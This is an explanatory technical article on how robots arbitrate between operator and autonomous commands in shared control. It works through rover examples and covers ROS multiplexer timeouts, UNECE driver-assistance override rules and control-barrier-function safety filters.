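# Arbitration between operator and autonomous commands in shared control of robots

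## How two commands become one robot motion

In shared control, a person and software operate one robot together. The operator gives commands through a joystick, a steering wheel, a hand controller or an interface that reads brain signals. The software, called the automation, issues its own motion commands and may be a classical path planner or a policy trained on data. Powered wheelchairs, surgical robots, rescue robots and cars that help with steering can all work this way.

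The operator and the automation can send commands at the same moment, but the robot has only one set of wheels or joints. Arbitration is the rule that turns the two commands into the one the robot executes. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a review by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, lists three things a designer typically has to specify: the form of the operator's input, the automation's own control policy, and arbitration. The review traces the term "shared control" to the early 1970s and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Signals to robots in space arrived late, which made direct steering hard, and the robots were not reliable enough to work alone. Between 2020 and 2024, three general robotics venues published 195 papers on shared-control systems, with assistive robots (49 papers) and general manipulation (46) the largest groups.

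### One rover, four rules

Suppose a rover stands 2 m from a wall. The operator pushes the stick to command 1.0 m/s forward, toward the wall, while the automation commands 0.5 m/s in reverse. The arbitration determines how the rover moves.

Under operator priority, any operator input replaces the automation's command. Under machine priority, the automation may limit or replace the operator's command, and in this example it replaces the command. Under blending, the rover executes a weighted mix of the two commands. In a negotiated handover, control passes only after one side requests it and the other consents, or under a concession rule that both sides follow. Until then, the rover follows the command of whichever side holds control. The table assumes that the rover reaches each speed instantly and that neither side changes its command.

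| Arbitration | What the rover executes | Distance to the wall after 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Operator priority | 1.0 m/s forward | 0 m |
| Machine priority, by replacement | 0.5 m/s in reverse | 3 m |
| Blending, equal weights | 0.25 m/s forward | 1.5 m |
| Negotiated handover, operator holds control | 1.0 m/s forward | 0 m |
| Negotiated handover, automation holds control | 0.5 m/s in reverse | 3 m |

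The blend produces a speed of 0.25 (half of 1.0 plus half of −0.5), which neither side commanded, and the rover still reaches the wall, after eight seconds instead of two. If the automation has two thirds of the weight instead of half, the rover does not move, although both sides are still commanding motion. Negotiated handover appears twice because its result depends on who had control beforehand. If the operator had control and the exchange of request and consent takes longer than two seconds, the rover hits the wall before the exchange is complete.

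In general, arbitration is a function u = f(h, m, x), where h is the operator's command, m is the automation's, x is the state, and u is the command that goes to the motors. Operator priority returns h whenever the stick is off centre and m otherwise. Machine priority returns m, or a trimmed version of h, when the state meets some condition, such as the wall being closer than a set limit. With the wall 20 m away, the machine-priority rover would normally pass the operator's 1.0 m/s through unchanged. Blending returns (1 − α)h + αm, where the machine share α runs from 0 to 1. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) uses the same convention, but some other papers reverse it. For negotiated handover, the state must include who holds control and whether a request is pending, as well as the rover's surroundings.

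Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) showed in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* that this formulation covers many arbitration methods. The blending weight α may depend on the distance to the goal, on the nearest object, or on a switch that the operator flips by hand. A system that gives full control to either the operator or the automation is a blend in which α is always 0 or 1. Early systems mostly switched in this way, often when the automation became confident about the operator's goal. According to *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026), the abrupt transitions could disorient users, and more recent work varies the weight smoothly.

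### Sharing control and trading it

The usual distinction between shared and traded control comes from a 1978 report on undersea robots by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) quotes the report's definition of shared control, in which "both human and computer are active at the same time". In traded control, they take turns.

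Blending is clearly a form of shared control, and negotiated handover a form of traded control. Operator priority and machine priority are harder to classify, because both sides may send commands throughout while the rover may obey only one of them at any instant. Oh, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Gradient Shared Control*, call every all-or-nothing allocation "control switching" and use the term "traded control" when the robot takes over for a whole sub-task.

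Abbink and colleagues want a narrower definition of shared control, in which human and robot act together, in one continuous cycle of perceiving and acting, on a task that either could carry out alone under ideal circumstances. This excludes traded control and plain warning systems. They add a design requirement that each side should directly perceive how the other is shaping the result, without waiting to infer it from the machine's motion. A rover that has an ordinary joystick and blends the two commands equally fails this requirement. The stick feels the same whether or not the automation agrees, so the operator discovers a disagreement by watching the rover move forward at a quarter of the requested speed.

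Shared control is not necessarily better than traded control. Abbink and colleagues allow that trading may be preferable when the operator has enough time to get back into the loop and respond, because the operator can then safely attend to something else in between. An operator whose robot is two seconds from a wall probably does not have enough time. Abbink and colleagues also hope that shared control will avoid many of the known problems of traded control, such as loss of skill and situation awareness, but they concede that solid evidence is missing, since researchers have mostly compared shared control with manual control. In the sample that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed, 32 papers used input blending and 12 used traded control, but these counts reflect what researchers like to build and do not settle which approach is better.

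### What operator and automation can disagree about

The arbitration described so far is over velocity, but Jiang and Arkin's *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction* describes a wider range, from low-level motion control to the goals of the mission. They divide a mission into goal setting, planning and execution, and count the phases in which human and robot may each seize control from the other. Many systems have no such phase, because the human sets the goal and plans, and the robot executes. At the other extreme, each may seize control in all three. Jiang and Arkin call initiative mixed only where each member of the team may intervene and take over, and they find that many systems labelled "mixed-initiative" let only the human do so.

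The rover's operator and its automation can conflict at any of these levels. Their goals conflict if the operator wants to inspect a crack in the wall while the automation is steering for a doorway. Their tasks conflict if the operator is searching for survivors when the automation starts a return to base for charging. A conflict at one level need not appear at another. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes an assistive arm whose user wants a tissue, but the direct path to the tissue also leads toward a cup. As long as the paths to the two objects coincide, the user and the automation may give matching motor commands while pursuing different goals.

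The operator and the automation can also call for different levels of autonomy. The level sets how much of the task the automation performs. A rover might have a teleoperation level, in which the operator steers, and an autonomous navigation level, in which the automation steers toward a destination the operator has chosen. Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-level scale in 1978. The SAE scale for road vehicles has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) defines a level more exactly, as the set of actions available to the automation.

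Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, point out that such scales barely address conflict. They have few levels, each level fixes the roles in advance, and they contain no rules for moving between levels. Under human-initiative control, which Tessier and Dehais call adjustable autonomy, only the operator may change the level. Under mixed-initiative control, the automation may change it too. In the literature, adaptive autonomy refers to systems in which only the automation may change it. An operator with sole charge of the level may react too slowly or wrongly, and an operator who cannot change it cannot take over when the robot misbehaves. Mixed initiative avoids both problems, but it allows conflict over the switch itself. For example, if a rover obeys the operator in one mode and the automation in the other, the two can keep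 overriding each other's choice of mode even when it is clear whose velocity command counts.

### Who may take control from whom

Tessier, of the French aerospace laboratory Onera, and Dehais, of the aeronautical institute ISAE, propose to describe these arrangements by authority instead of autonomy. Autonomy is a property of the machine. Authority is a relation between two agents over some resource, such as the rover's wheels, and it treats human and machine alike. It comes in three strengths:

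- Access: the agent can use the resource to pursue a goal.
- Pre-emptability: the agent can use the resource as soon as it needs to, taking it from the other agent if the other is already using it.
- Control guarantee: once the agent has the resource, the other agent cannot take it away.

When one agent gains control, the other loses it. For example, if the operator obtains a control guarantee over the wheels, the automation loses its pre-emptability. In this model, it also loses access to the wheels, even when the operator is not using them.

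Operator priority gives the operator pre-emptability and the automation access. The automation drives while the stick is centred and loses control of the wheels when the operator moves it. A control guarantee for the operator would be stronger, because the automation could not regain control even after the operator let go. Machine priority by replacement reverses these roles, and if the operator cannot override the automatic retreat from the wall, the automation has a control guarantee once it steps in. Tessier and Dehais mention an aviation case in which the autopilot can take over from the crew to protect the aircraft's flight domain.

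Blending fits the model badly because, in the model, only one agent holds the resource at a time, whereas a blend lets both control the wheels. If the machine's share α is fixed somewhere between 0 and 1, neither side can displace the other, though either can cancel much of what the other does. If the automation sets α itself, it can raise α toward 1 and gradually take control of the wheels, which is effectively pre-emption.

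The model is most useful where the two sides have equal authority. If both have pre-emptability, each can take the wheels from the other. The operator takes them and drives forward, the automation detects the wall inside its limit and takes them back, and the operator, who still wants to go forward, takes them again. The rules allow every takeover, and each side still has a reason for the next one, because the wall and whatever the operator wanted to look at are both still there. The cycle can continue until one side gives up or the situation changes, and Tessier and Dehais judge the result inefficient or even dangerous. Such a cycle is usually called a conflict for control. They give an example from their own experiments, in which a robot with a failing battery set off for its base while the operator was still trying to steer it.

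If both sides only have access to the wheels, neither can take them from the other, so whichever side lacks them has to wait for a release. A negotiated handover starts from this state, with a request and consent meant to end the wait. Tessier and Dehais call mutual access a "cooperation context", the only one of their authority states they do not count as a potential conflict. That seems too generous for a rover near a wall. If the operator holds the wheels and does not notice the automation's request, the automation waits and the rover drives into the wall, even though neither side has broken a rule.

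### Fighting the automation

An operator is fighting the automation when they continuously or repeatedly give input against its command, often without knowing why the robot resists. Oh and colleagues use "fighting" for cases where assistance goes against the user's intentions, so the user works against it and the workload rises.

*From Shared Control to Symbiosis* (Varga, Ianniello and colleagues, 2026) measures how far two commands oppose each other using two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, opposition in direction, is ½(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the commands. It is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions. The second, mismatch in effort, is the difference between the commands' sizes divided by the sum of their sizes. For the rover, opposition in direction is 1 and mismatch in effort is 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. A controller can use these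 numbers to detect that the two sides disagree, but not to determine why. The rover's pair of commands, for example, could arise from at least three different causes.

The operator and the automation can conflict because they have different goals. Varga and colleagues simulated this case with a point mass steered by an equal, fixed blend of commands from two controllers, one of which stands in for the human. Both controllers receive the exact position and speed of the mass, but their targets lie 0.6 units apart. The published gains imply that the mass comes to rest about 0.25 units from the human's target and 0.35 from the automation's, where the two controllers are still pushing but their pushes cancel. A real person might give up or push harder, which the simulation doesn't model. It does show that a conflict can last even when both sides are fully informed and neither makes a mistake.

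The operator and the automation can issue opposing commands even when they share a goal, because they have different information. A rover's laser scanner may detect a wall while the operator is watching video that is several seconds old, or the scanner may register a solid surface that the operator can see is a plastic curtain. Operators also often lack information about the automation itself. *Legible Shared Autonomy* reports that when users cannot tell what the robot has inferred about their goal, they keep giving input it no longer needs if the inference is right, and if it is wrong, they notice only after the motion has clearly diverged from what they wanted. Watching the robot does not always help, since its motion alone may not reveal the inference, as *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) argues.

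In a user study for *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026), ordinary assistance failed in some cases to reduce the measured disagreement between human and robot, and in one scenario it did worse than no assistance. A version that conveyed the robot's intent to the operator improved agreement. The paper attributes the failures to the lack of communication. This is plausible, but the added guidance also helped operators give better commands, which alone could have improved agreement.

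An operator who doesn't know which rule is in force can also end up fighting the automation. Someone who expects operator priority and meets machine priority will think the reversing rover is faulty. The natural response is to push the stick further, but the effect depends on the rule. Under an equal blend, a command of 2.5 m/s, if the stick goes that far, yields the 1.0 m/s the operator wanted. Under machine priority by replacement, pushing further has no effect. Under negotiated handover, the operator has to send a request, and pushing the stick may not count as one.

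Itoh, Flemisch and Abbink (2016), in *A hierarchical framework to analyze shared control conflicts between human and machine*, divide the sources of conflict more finely, into intent, information gathering, information processing, decision-making and the implementation of actions. They don't list ignorance of the rule separately, but it needs separate treatment here because neither better sensors nor agreement about the goal would fix it. They consider conflict a nuisance that degrades performance when the human is right, but desirable when the machine is right, because it warns the operator or leads to a proper correction. By this reasoning, the rover should resist the operator if the wall is real.

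Aviation researchers have studied the operator's side of this for longer than roboticists have. They use the term automation surprise for cases where the crew does not expect what the automated system does or fails to do. According to Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, the risk is greatest when the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the crew does not fully understand how the system works, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Mauro, in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, identifies two main causes, an inadequate mental model of the automation and inadequate information about its present state, and argues that they need different remedies. An operator who has never learned that the rover can overrule the stick needs training, while one who knows this but cannot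 tell whether it is happening now needs a better display. Even then, the operator may not read the display. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally discovered their misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the instruments, sometimes too late to recover.

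## Operator priority and what happens when the stick is released

A designer programming operator priority has to decide what counts as input, how the software suppresses autonomous commands, and when those commands may resume. The last decision is difficult because an operator who releases the stick may want the robot to continue its task, stay where it is, or wait briefly while they look at the screen.

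### The rule as an algorithm

The software repeats the same steps many times a second. It reads the stick and compares the deflection with a deadband, a small range around the centre that counts as no input. Sticks rarely spring back to exactly zero, so without a deadband a worn joystick could override the automation permanently. If the deflection is outside the deadband, the software records the time as t_last. It then chooses the command:

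u = h if t − t_last ≤ T, otherwise u = m

As before, h is the operator's command and m the automation's. The operator keeps control for a time T after the last input. If T is zero, the override is momentary and the automation resumes as soon as the stick is centred. If T is a few seconds, the override is timed. If T is infinite, the override is latched, and the automation resumes only when the operator hands control back, for instance with a button. During a timed or latched override, the rover stands still after the operator lets go, because the operator still has control and h is zero.

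### A multiplexer with a half-second timeout

Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source collection of robot software. Its twist_mux package is a multiplexer that receives velocity commands from several sources and forwards those of one source to the wheels. Each source has a priority from 0 to 255 and a timeout. In the documentation's example, the joystick has priority 100, a keyboard 90 and the navigation software 10, all with a timeout of 0.5 s. The multiplexer forwards a command unchanged unless a source with higher priority has sent one within that source's timeout.

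The source code in ROS's *Program Listing for File topic_handle.hpp* does not check the velocities when it looks for operator input, so any message from the joystick counts, including a command of zero. The rover's behavior on release therefore depends on the program that reads the joystick. If that program keeps sending zeros, the timeout never expires and the rover stays where it is, but if it stops sending messages, the navigation software takes control after half a second.

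Suppose the automation is driving a rover to a doorway at 0.5 m/s and issuing ten commands a second, while the operator wants to look at a crack in the wall to the left. The stick stops sending commands when the operator releases it.

| Time | Operator | What reaches the wheels | Rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Hands off the stick | Automation's commands | Drives toward the doorway |
| 1.0 s | Steers left | Operator's commands | Turns and drives toward the crack |
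| 4.0 s | Lets go to study the picture | Operator's last command | Continues or stops, depending on the motor controller |
| 4.1 to 4.5 s | Studies the picture | Nothing new | As above |
| 4.6 s | Still studying the picture | Automation's commands | Turns back toward the doorway |

If the motor controller holds the last command, a rover moving at 0.5 m/s travels 0.3 m between when the operator releases the stick and when the automation resumes control. The rover then turns away from the crack toward the doorway, which is still the navigation software's goal because the multiplexer handles only velocities. An operator who doesn't know about the timeout sees the robot follow commands for three seconds and then change course for no visible reason.

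Changing the timeout doesn't solve this. The example settings for ROS's *twist mux controller*, a newer multiplexer, use 0.2 s, which would make the rover turn back even sooner. A timeout of ten seconds would give the operator more time to look at the crack, but the rover would also stand idle for ten seconds after every small correction. The multiplexer also cannot distinguish a released stick from a broken radio link. If the link drops for longer than the timeout, the automation starts driving while the operator is still holding the stick over.

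A better remedy is for the software to cancel the doorway goal when the operator takes over, or to ask the operator whether to keep it when the stick is released. Either option requires a connection between the override and the planner, which a velocity multiplexer does not provide.

### Latching the override

The twist_mux package also supports locks, which are on/off signals with their own priorities. A lock at priority 100 blocks the navigation software at priority 10, even when the joystick is silent, but leaves a joystick at priority 100 working. PAL Robotics' *joystick_relay*, a companion program in the same package, has a control that turns joystick priority on or off. A designer can also give a lock a timeout, so that losing the lock's signal engages the lock and keeps the automation from driving, whereas losing the joystick's signal lets the automation drive.

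The *mux* in the older ROS has no priorities. It changes source only when it receives an explicit request, so an operator who grabs the stick without first requesting the switch has no effect on the robot.

With a latched override, the rover would have stayed at the crack. However, the operator can forget to hand control back, leaving the robot waiting for commands. An accidental override also lasts longer. If someone brushes the stick, a robot with a momentary override swerves briefly, but a latched override keeps the automation off until somebody notices.

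Vehicle regulations combine latched and momentary overrides. *UN Regulation No 171* (UNECE, 2024) sets rules for driver assistance that steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible. Braking harder than the system triggers a latched override, after which speed control may not resume until the driver takes a separate action. Accelerating harder than the system triggers a momentary override, after which speed control resumes by itself, based on the current maximum speed.

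The difference makes sense because a driver who brakes has probably seen a danger that the system missed, which may still be there after the driver releases the brake, whereas a driver who accelerates may only want to pass a lorry. The regulation also bars the system from resuming speed control without driver input after an emergency system has stopped the car. For steering, the override clause specifies when the driver gains control but sets no condition for assistance to return. According to UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), the forum adopted the 02 series of amendments to the regulation in June 2026.

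### How hard the operator has to push

A joystick moves only when somebody moves it, but in a car that steers itself, the automation may be turning the same wheel the driver holds. The system can then infer little about the driver's intent from the wheel's position, so it has to measure the force the driver applies. The threshold for an override must be high enough that a knee against the wheel doesn't disengage the automated steering, but low enough that the car doesn't steer back toward a pothole when the driver gently steers around it.

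To keep the threshold from being too high, Regulation 171 limits the effort needed to override the steering to 50 N, roughly the weight of 5 kg. The vehicle manufacturers' organisation OICA reported a bench test of this limit, after which all participants agreed that they could handle it easily. The test shows that people are strong enough to override the system, but a light correction may involve much less than 50 N. The regulation therefore allows the system to accept minor steering corrections, such as avoiding a pothole.

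UNECE Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, guards against an override threshold that is too low. The car drives itself in its lane until it asks the driver to take over, and a steering override switches the whole system off. The threshold must combine a force with a duration, so that a brief knock does not count, and it must vary with whether the driver is attentive. The system counts the driver as attentive if they are looking at the road or the mirrors, or have their head turned toward the driving task. The manufacturer sets the values and must justify them. Presumably a driver who is watching the road should need less force than one who is reaching for a bag on the back seat. Once the system is off, no other function may automatically take over continuous steering or speed control, and the car must signal the change to the driver.

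Some robots avoid the threshold problem with a separate switch. STRANDS's *Scitos cmd vel mux* describes a research robot whose joystick gains priority when the operator presses a dead-man switch, which works only while held down. Knocking the stick by accident does not take control, but an operator in a hurry has to remember to press the switch.

### Taking over the steering but not the speed

A velocity command for a rover contains both a forward speed and a rate of turn. Because twist_mux passes on each command whole, an operator who pushes the stick purely sideways also commands a forward speed of zero. The rover stops and turns on the spot, even if the operator only wanted to adjust its course.

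Under Regulation 171, steering input overrides the automatic steering, and the pedals separately override the speed control. A driver can therefore steer into a motorway exit while the car is still holding its speed automatically. This partial override is risky when the driver believes they have taken over completely. The regulation requires the car to show whether the system or a feature is active or on standby, but a driver in a tight exit curve may not be looking at the dashboard.

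The reverse case, in which the driver presses the accelerator with no hands on the wheel, may be worse. The car can then exceed the country's maximum speed limit, above which the system is no longer allowed to assist. If the system simply switched off, nobody would be steering. Regulation 171 requires the manufacturer to keep the car controllable at this point, for example by having the system steer until the driver's hands are back on the wheel. Under Regulation 157, any deliberate press of the brake or accelerator triggers a request for the driver to take over, but this switches the system off only if the driver is also holding the wheel.

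### Commands that arrive late

The timeout in twist_mux protects the robot when commands stop arriving, but not when they arrive late. The code records when each command arrived, and the original message format doesn't include the time the operator sent it. A command that spent two seconds on a slow link is therefore treated as new.

Suppose the automation is moving the rover toward a wall at 0.5 m/s. When the wall is 2 m away, the operator pushes the stick for one second at 1.0 m/s to bring the rover within 1 m of it. The commands take two seconds to arrive, and by then the automation has already covered that metre. The operator's push then drives the rover the remaining metre into the wall. Even if the automation has detected the wall and commanded a stop, the joystick commands override it. The multiplexer also blocks the automation from backing away for half a second after the last joystick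 command arrives.

ROS's *twist_mux* package has accepted time-stamped commands since October 2024. A time stamp lets the receiver reject old commands, if the clocks at both ends agree and someone writes code to check each command's age. But if the link always delays commands by two seconds, rejecting every command older than one second leaves the operator with no control. Commands that stay valid for longer suit such a link better. For example, a destination on a map is usually still sensible after two seconds, while a velocity may not be.

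### Leaving the switch to the operator

If the operator has a button that switches between levels of autonomy, designers can avoid guessing what a released stick means. This approach, called human-initiative control, works like a latched override. Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues compared it with teleoperation alone and autonomy alone in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (2016).

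Twenty-four people drove a simulated robot through an 11 by 13.5 m maze and back, once in each mode, and 23 produced usable data. In the autonomy mode, they clicked a destination on a map and the robot drove there. In one part of the maze, the experimenters added noise to the robot's laser scanner, which made its navigation worse. In another, they gave participants a second task, judging whether pairs of pictured 3D objects were identical, and told them to prioritize it over driving. Each difficulty occurred once on the way out and once on the way back. All participants had first completed a training course in every mode without a collision.

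| Mean result | Human-initiative | Teleoperation | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 413.6 s | 429.6 s | 483.9 s |
| Collisions | 0.57 | 2.43 | 0.61 |
| Rated workload | 41.4 | 47.8 | 35.2 |

Operators were significantly faster with the button than in either of the other modes. They had about a quarter as many collisions as in teleoperation, and about as few as in autonomy. Performance on the picture task did not differ significantly between the modes. Participants found switching more demanding than autonomy, which Chiou and colleagues suggest may reflect the effort of deciding when to switch. Many still preferred switching and described it as "more fun".

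Chiou and colleagues conclude that trained operators make good decisions about when to switch, but their experiment made those decisions fairly easy. The appearance of the picture cards signalled when handing over would help, the two difficulties never overlapped, and each returned in the same place on the way back. Because the screen also showed which mode was in use, the experiment provides little evidence about operators who are unsure whose command prevails. It also did not test direct opposition between two commands, since only one side drove in each mode.

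Operators also used the button in different ways. One participant in Chiou's *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation Between an Operator and an AI-Based Control* (2017) used the latched control as a momentary override. He switched 37 times, briefly taking over wherever he thought the robot was driving poorly, such as around sharp corners.

### When the operator is absent, overloaded or wrong

The main objection to operator priority is that it relies on the operator to notice when the automation should drive, and to let it. Chiou and colleagues themselves point out that an overloaded operator may be too preoccupied to hand over control when doing so would help most. In their recordings, most of the collisions in teleoperation happened during the picture task, among participants who tried to do both tasks at once.

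In a later simulation in Chiou's thesis, both the operator and the automation could switch autonomy levels. The automation compared the robot's progress toward the goal with the speed that a planner estimated was achievable, and switched based on the gap. This mixed-initiative system significantly outperformed human-initiative control, in which only the operator could switch, using a button, on the driving task. Participants also rated human-initiative control the hardest of the modes tested. In a further experiment with a real robot, human-initiative control again beat teleoperation, which gave operators no choice of mode.

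A latched robot can wait indefinitely for an absent operator, but a car cannot, so it needs a different safeguard. Regulation 171 requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and gaze. Above 10 km/h, it must warn a driver who has looked away for five seconds, intensify the warning within another three, and start bringing itself to a safe stop at most ten seconds after that. These limits add up to 18 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 500 m. UNECE concedes that such monitoring cannot directly detect a driver who is watching the road but thinking about something else.

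A button or a gaze monitor does not help when the operator is attentive but mistaken. Under strict operator priority, the robot with the failing battery in Tessier and Dehais's experiments could not have set off for its base while the operator kept steering. Regulation 157 makes an exception to the driver's priority by allowing the car to reduce or suppress driver input that creates a risk of imminent collision.

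## Machine priority in systems that limit or override the operator

A car uses machine priority when it suppresses a driver's input to prevent an imminent collision. The automation can refuse the operator's command, alter it only as much as safety requires, or take over entirely. If an operator drives a rover toward a wall, the automation can stop the rover by refusing the command, slow it by altering the command, or take over and perhaps reverse it.

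### Refusing, altering and taking over

*VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (Pappas, Chiou and colleagues, 2020) uses the term safeguard operation for systems that stop an operator's unsafe commands. One of its examples is a lunar rover, whose operator might see an obstacle too late because of the signal delay. Blocking commands takes little computation, but the system either allows a command in full or blocks it. A rover barred from going within 1 m of a wall drives at full speed up to that limit and then stops abruptly, or overshoots it if the brakes are slow.

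In a takeover, the automation carries out its own manoeuvre. For example, a robot with a low battery heads for its base while the operator is still steering. Aircraft also have such systems. In December 2025, Garmin's Autoland took control of a King Air turboprop that had lost cabin pressure and landed it in Colorado, the system's first activation in service. AIN (2026) reported that the pilots were conscious but chose to leave Autoland engaged.

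A system can override some commands and only slow others. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a robot whose operator handles an open bag of sweets. The software overrides the operator to prevent a spill if they grip the bag by its base and pull up sharply, but only slows the motion if they move the bag from side to side. Safety limits can therefore cover hazards other than collisions.

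### The smallest safe change

Altering a command as little as possible is an optimisation problem. Many times a second, software called a safety filter solves

u = argmin ‖v − h‖², over all commands v that are safe in the current state

where h is the operator's command and u is the one the robot executes. If h is already safe, the closest safe command is h itself, and the filter changes nothing. The automation's own command m does not appear in the formula. A filter of this kind needs no destination or plan, only a definition of "safe".

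A control barrier function can supply that definition. It is a quantity b that measures how much room the robot has left, positive on the safe side of the limit and zero at the limit. The filter allows b to shrink only at a rate proportional to its current value:

db/dt ≥ −γb

The gain γ sets how quickly the robot may use up the remaining room. For a rover that must stay at least 1 m from a wall, b is d − 1, where d is the distance to the wall in metres. Driving forward at speed v reduces d by v metres each second, so the constraint becomes v ≤ γ(d − 1). With a gain of 0.5 per second and the wall 2 m away, the permitted speed is 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 m/s. If the operator requests 1.0 m/s, the rover drives at 0.5 m/s. A request for 0.3 m/s or any request to reverse passes unchanged.

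The limit tightens as the wall gets nearer. The table shows what happens if the operator keeps the stick at 1.0 m/s.

| Time | Distance to the wall | Permitted speed | Share of the request executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.00 m | 0.50 m/s | 50% |
| 2 s | 1.37 m | 0.18 m/s | 18% |
| 4 s | 1.14 m | 0.07 m/s | 7% |
| 6 s | 1.05 m | 0.02 m/s | 2% |

In this idealised model, the rover never quite reaches the 1 m line. A higher gain makes the filter act later and more abruptly. With a gain of 0.5, the filter starts to slow a rover travelling at 1.0 m/s when the wall is 3 m away. With a gain of 5, it starts at 1.2 m, and the rover must decelerate at 5 m/s², roughly like a car braking hard. No single gain is likely to suit every situation. *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (2026) gives the example of an operator who wants early, strong interventions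 near pedestrians and weaker ones near fixed obstacles.

The formula can also make the rover move by itself. If someone puts a box down 0.8 m in front of the rover, which is too close, the permitted speed becomes −0.1 m/s and the rover backs away even if nobody is touching the stick. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, avoid this in a filter for the arms of a remotely operated humanoid robot. Past the limit, their filter stops the arm from moving any closer but does not push it away.

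A barrier function's guarantee depends on accurate distances and on motors that deliver the commanded speed, but not on the operator's behaviour. In *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees*, Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2016) look for the smallest change to the operator's whole strategy that keeps the probability of an accident below a set limit, such as a wheelchair's chance of hitting a robotic vacuum cleaner while crossing a room. This method accounts for the entire route, whereas the rover's filter covers only the next instant. However, its guarantee holds only if the operator behaves as the model predicts.

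### Why operators push harder

The rover in the table appears to be failing to an operator who does not know about the filter, because it has slowed to a crawl although the operator has not moved the stick. The cause could be a limit, a fault such as a weak battery, or a slow radio link that has not yet delivered the latest command. The operator should choose another route or use an override if the cause is a limit, stop if it is a fault, and wait if it is a delay.

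Pushing the stick further does not help, because at 2 m from the wall the filter still limits a request for 2.5 m/s to 0.5 m/s. The operator would learn more by pulling back, since the filter lets reverse commands through unchanged. If the rover promptly backs away, its motors and link are working. But an operator who wants to go forward has little reason to try this.

Nothing in the optimisation ends a conflict between the operator and the filter. In a test for *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a user steered a humanoid's hand toward an obstacle and then repeated the motion three times. The filter altered the command every time. The user did this deliberately, but someone who mistook the filter for a fault could keep repeating a command in the same way.

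Liu and colleagues added a takeover because their filter alone would hold the robot's tool at the boundary for as long as the operator kept pushing. If the tool is at the boundary and the command still points inward, the arm returns to its starting pose. The operator must then recalibrate and explicitly resume before the arm will follow commands again. This ends the conflict between operator and filter but interrupts the work. In two of the twelve test rounds, the arm retreated before it had made its closest approach to the switch the operator was supposed to use.

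The rover can also surprise the operator when the limit rises. Suppose the obstacle in front of it is a person, and the operator, frustrated by the slow progress, has pushed the stick to 2.5 m/s. When the person steps aside, leaving 10 m of clear floor, the permitted speed jumps from 0.07 to 4.5 m/s, so the rover accelerates abruptly to the full 2.5 m/s.

In *Variable-Scaling Rate Control for Collision-Free Teleoperation of an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (Zhang and Khurshid, 2019), fifteen people used a joystick to steer a simulated drone through a corridor 1 m wide and stop at a target just beyond the exit. Three of the control methods reduced the drone's speed toward zero as the risk of hitting a wall rose, and nobody hit a wall with any of them. At the exit, however, the same stick position suddenly produced a higher speed. Nearly all participants overshot the target with two of these methods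 and about half did with the third, compared with three people when the walls had no effect on speed. Zhang and Khurshid recommend limiting how fast the speed can rise again.

The three methods also differed in how much they slowed people down. The most conservative reduced speed in every direction according to the nearest wall, even when the operator was steering away from it, and significantly lengthened the task. The third method considered only obstacles in the direction of travel, separately along and across the corridor. It did not measurably lengthen the task compared with ordinary control, and nine of the fifteen participants liked it best.

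### Wrong data and legitimate contact

A filter enforces its limit against the obstacles in its data, whether or not they exist. If the rover's scanner mistakes a plastic curtain for a wall, the filter stops the rover 1 m short of it. If the scanner misses a glass wall, the filter lets the rover drive into it at full speed. Zhang and Khurshid suggest that falsely detected obstacles may make an operator override necessary. An override lets the operator drive through the curtain, but it also lets a mistaken operator drive into a real wall. Without an adequate override, wrong data can be disastrous, as when automatic trim repeatedly pushed an airliner's nose down against its pilots' efforts.

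Old data can block a legitimate action as well. In a simulation, Liu and colleagues had a humanoid press a button on a panel. When they rotated the panel by 5° without updating the filter's map, the robot went through every phase of the movement but never pressed the button. It still succeeded when they shifted the panel sideways by 30 mm.

The filter's software can also get stuck. In one round with the real robot, the tool moved past the edge of the box that represented a neighbouring switch on the map. The software could not compute a valid constraint there, so it held the arm still. Because the arm was not moving, the following calculations failed too, and the arm stayed frozen for 61.38 s, until the operator requested a manual return. A panel in the operator's headset shows the filter's state, including whether it is waiting, but the "waiting" label does not distinguish a brief wait from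 one that will never end by itself. Most waits in the tests lasted no more than two control cycles, or about 0.04 s.

Even with correct data, the safety rule may be too strict for the task. Pappas and colleagues describe an earlier method that overrode unsafe commands but needed a separate control mode to get a robot through narrow passages such as doorways. Widening the permitted gap would not help, since the robot has to pass close to both sides of the doorframe.

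Tasks that require contact are harder still, because a rule against contact prevents the operator from doing them. Liu and colleagues' filter keeps the robot's tool 5 cm away from obstacles, which would make it impossible to operate a switch. The operator therefore selects the target switch beforehand, and the software removes it from the list of obstacles. In a test with two unpowered switches on a wall, the operator worked the target in ten of twelve rounds. In every round, the operator then deliberately steered toward the other switch, but the tool never touched it. Both failures to work the target came after a change of target, and the operator attributed them to the arm's limited reach.

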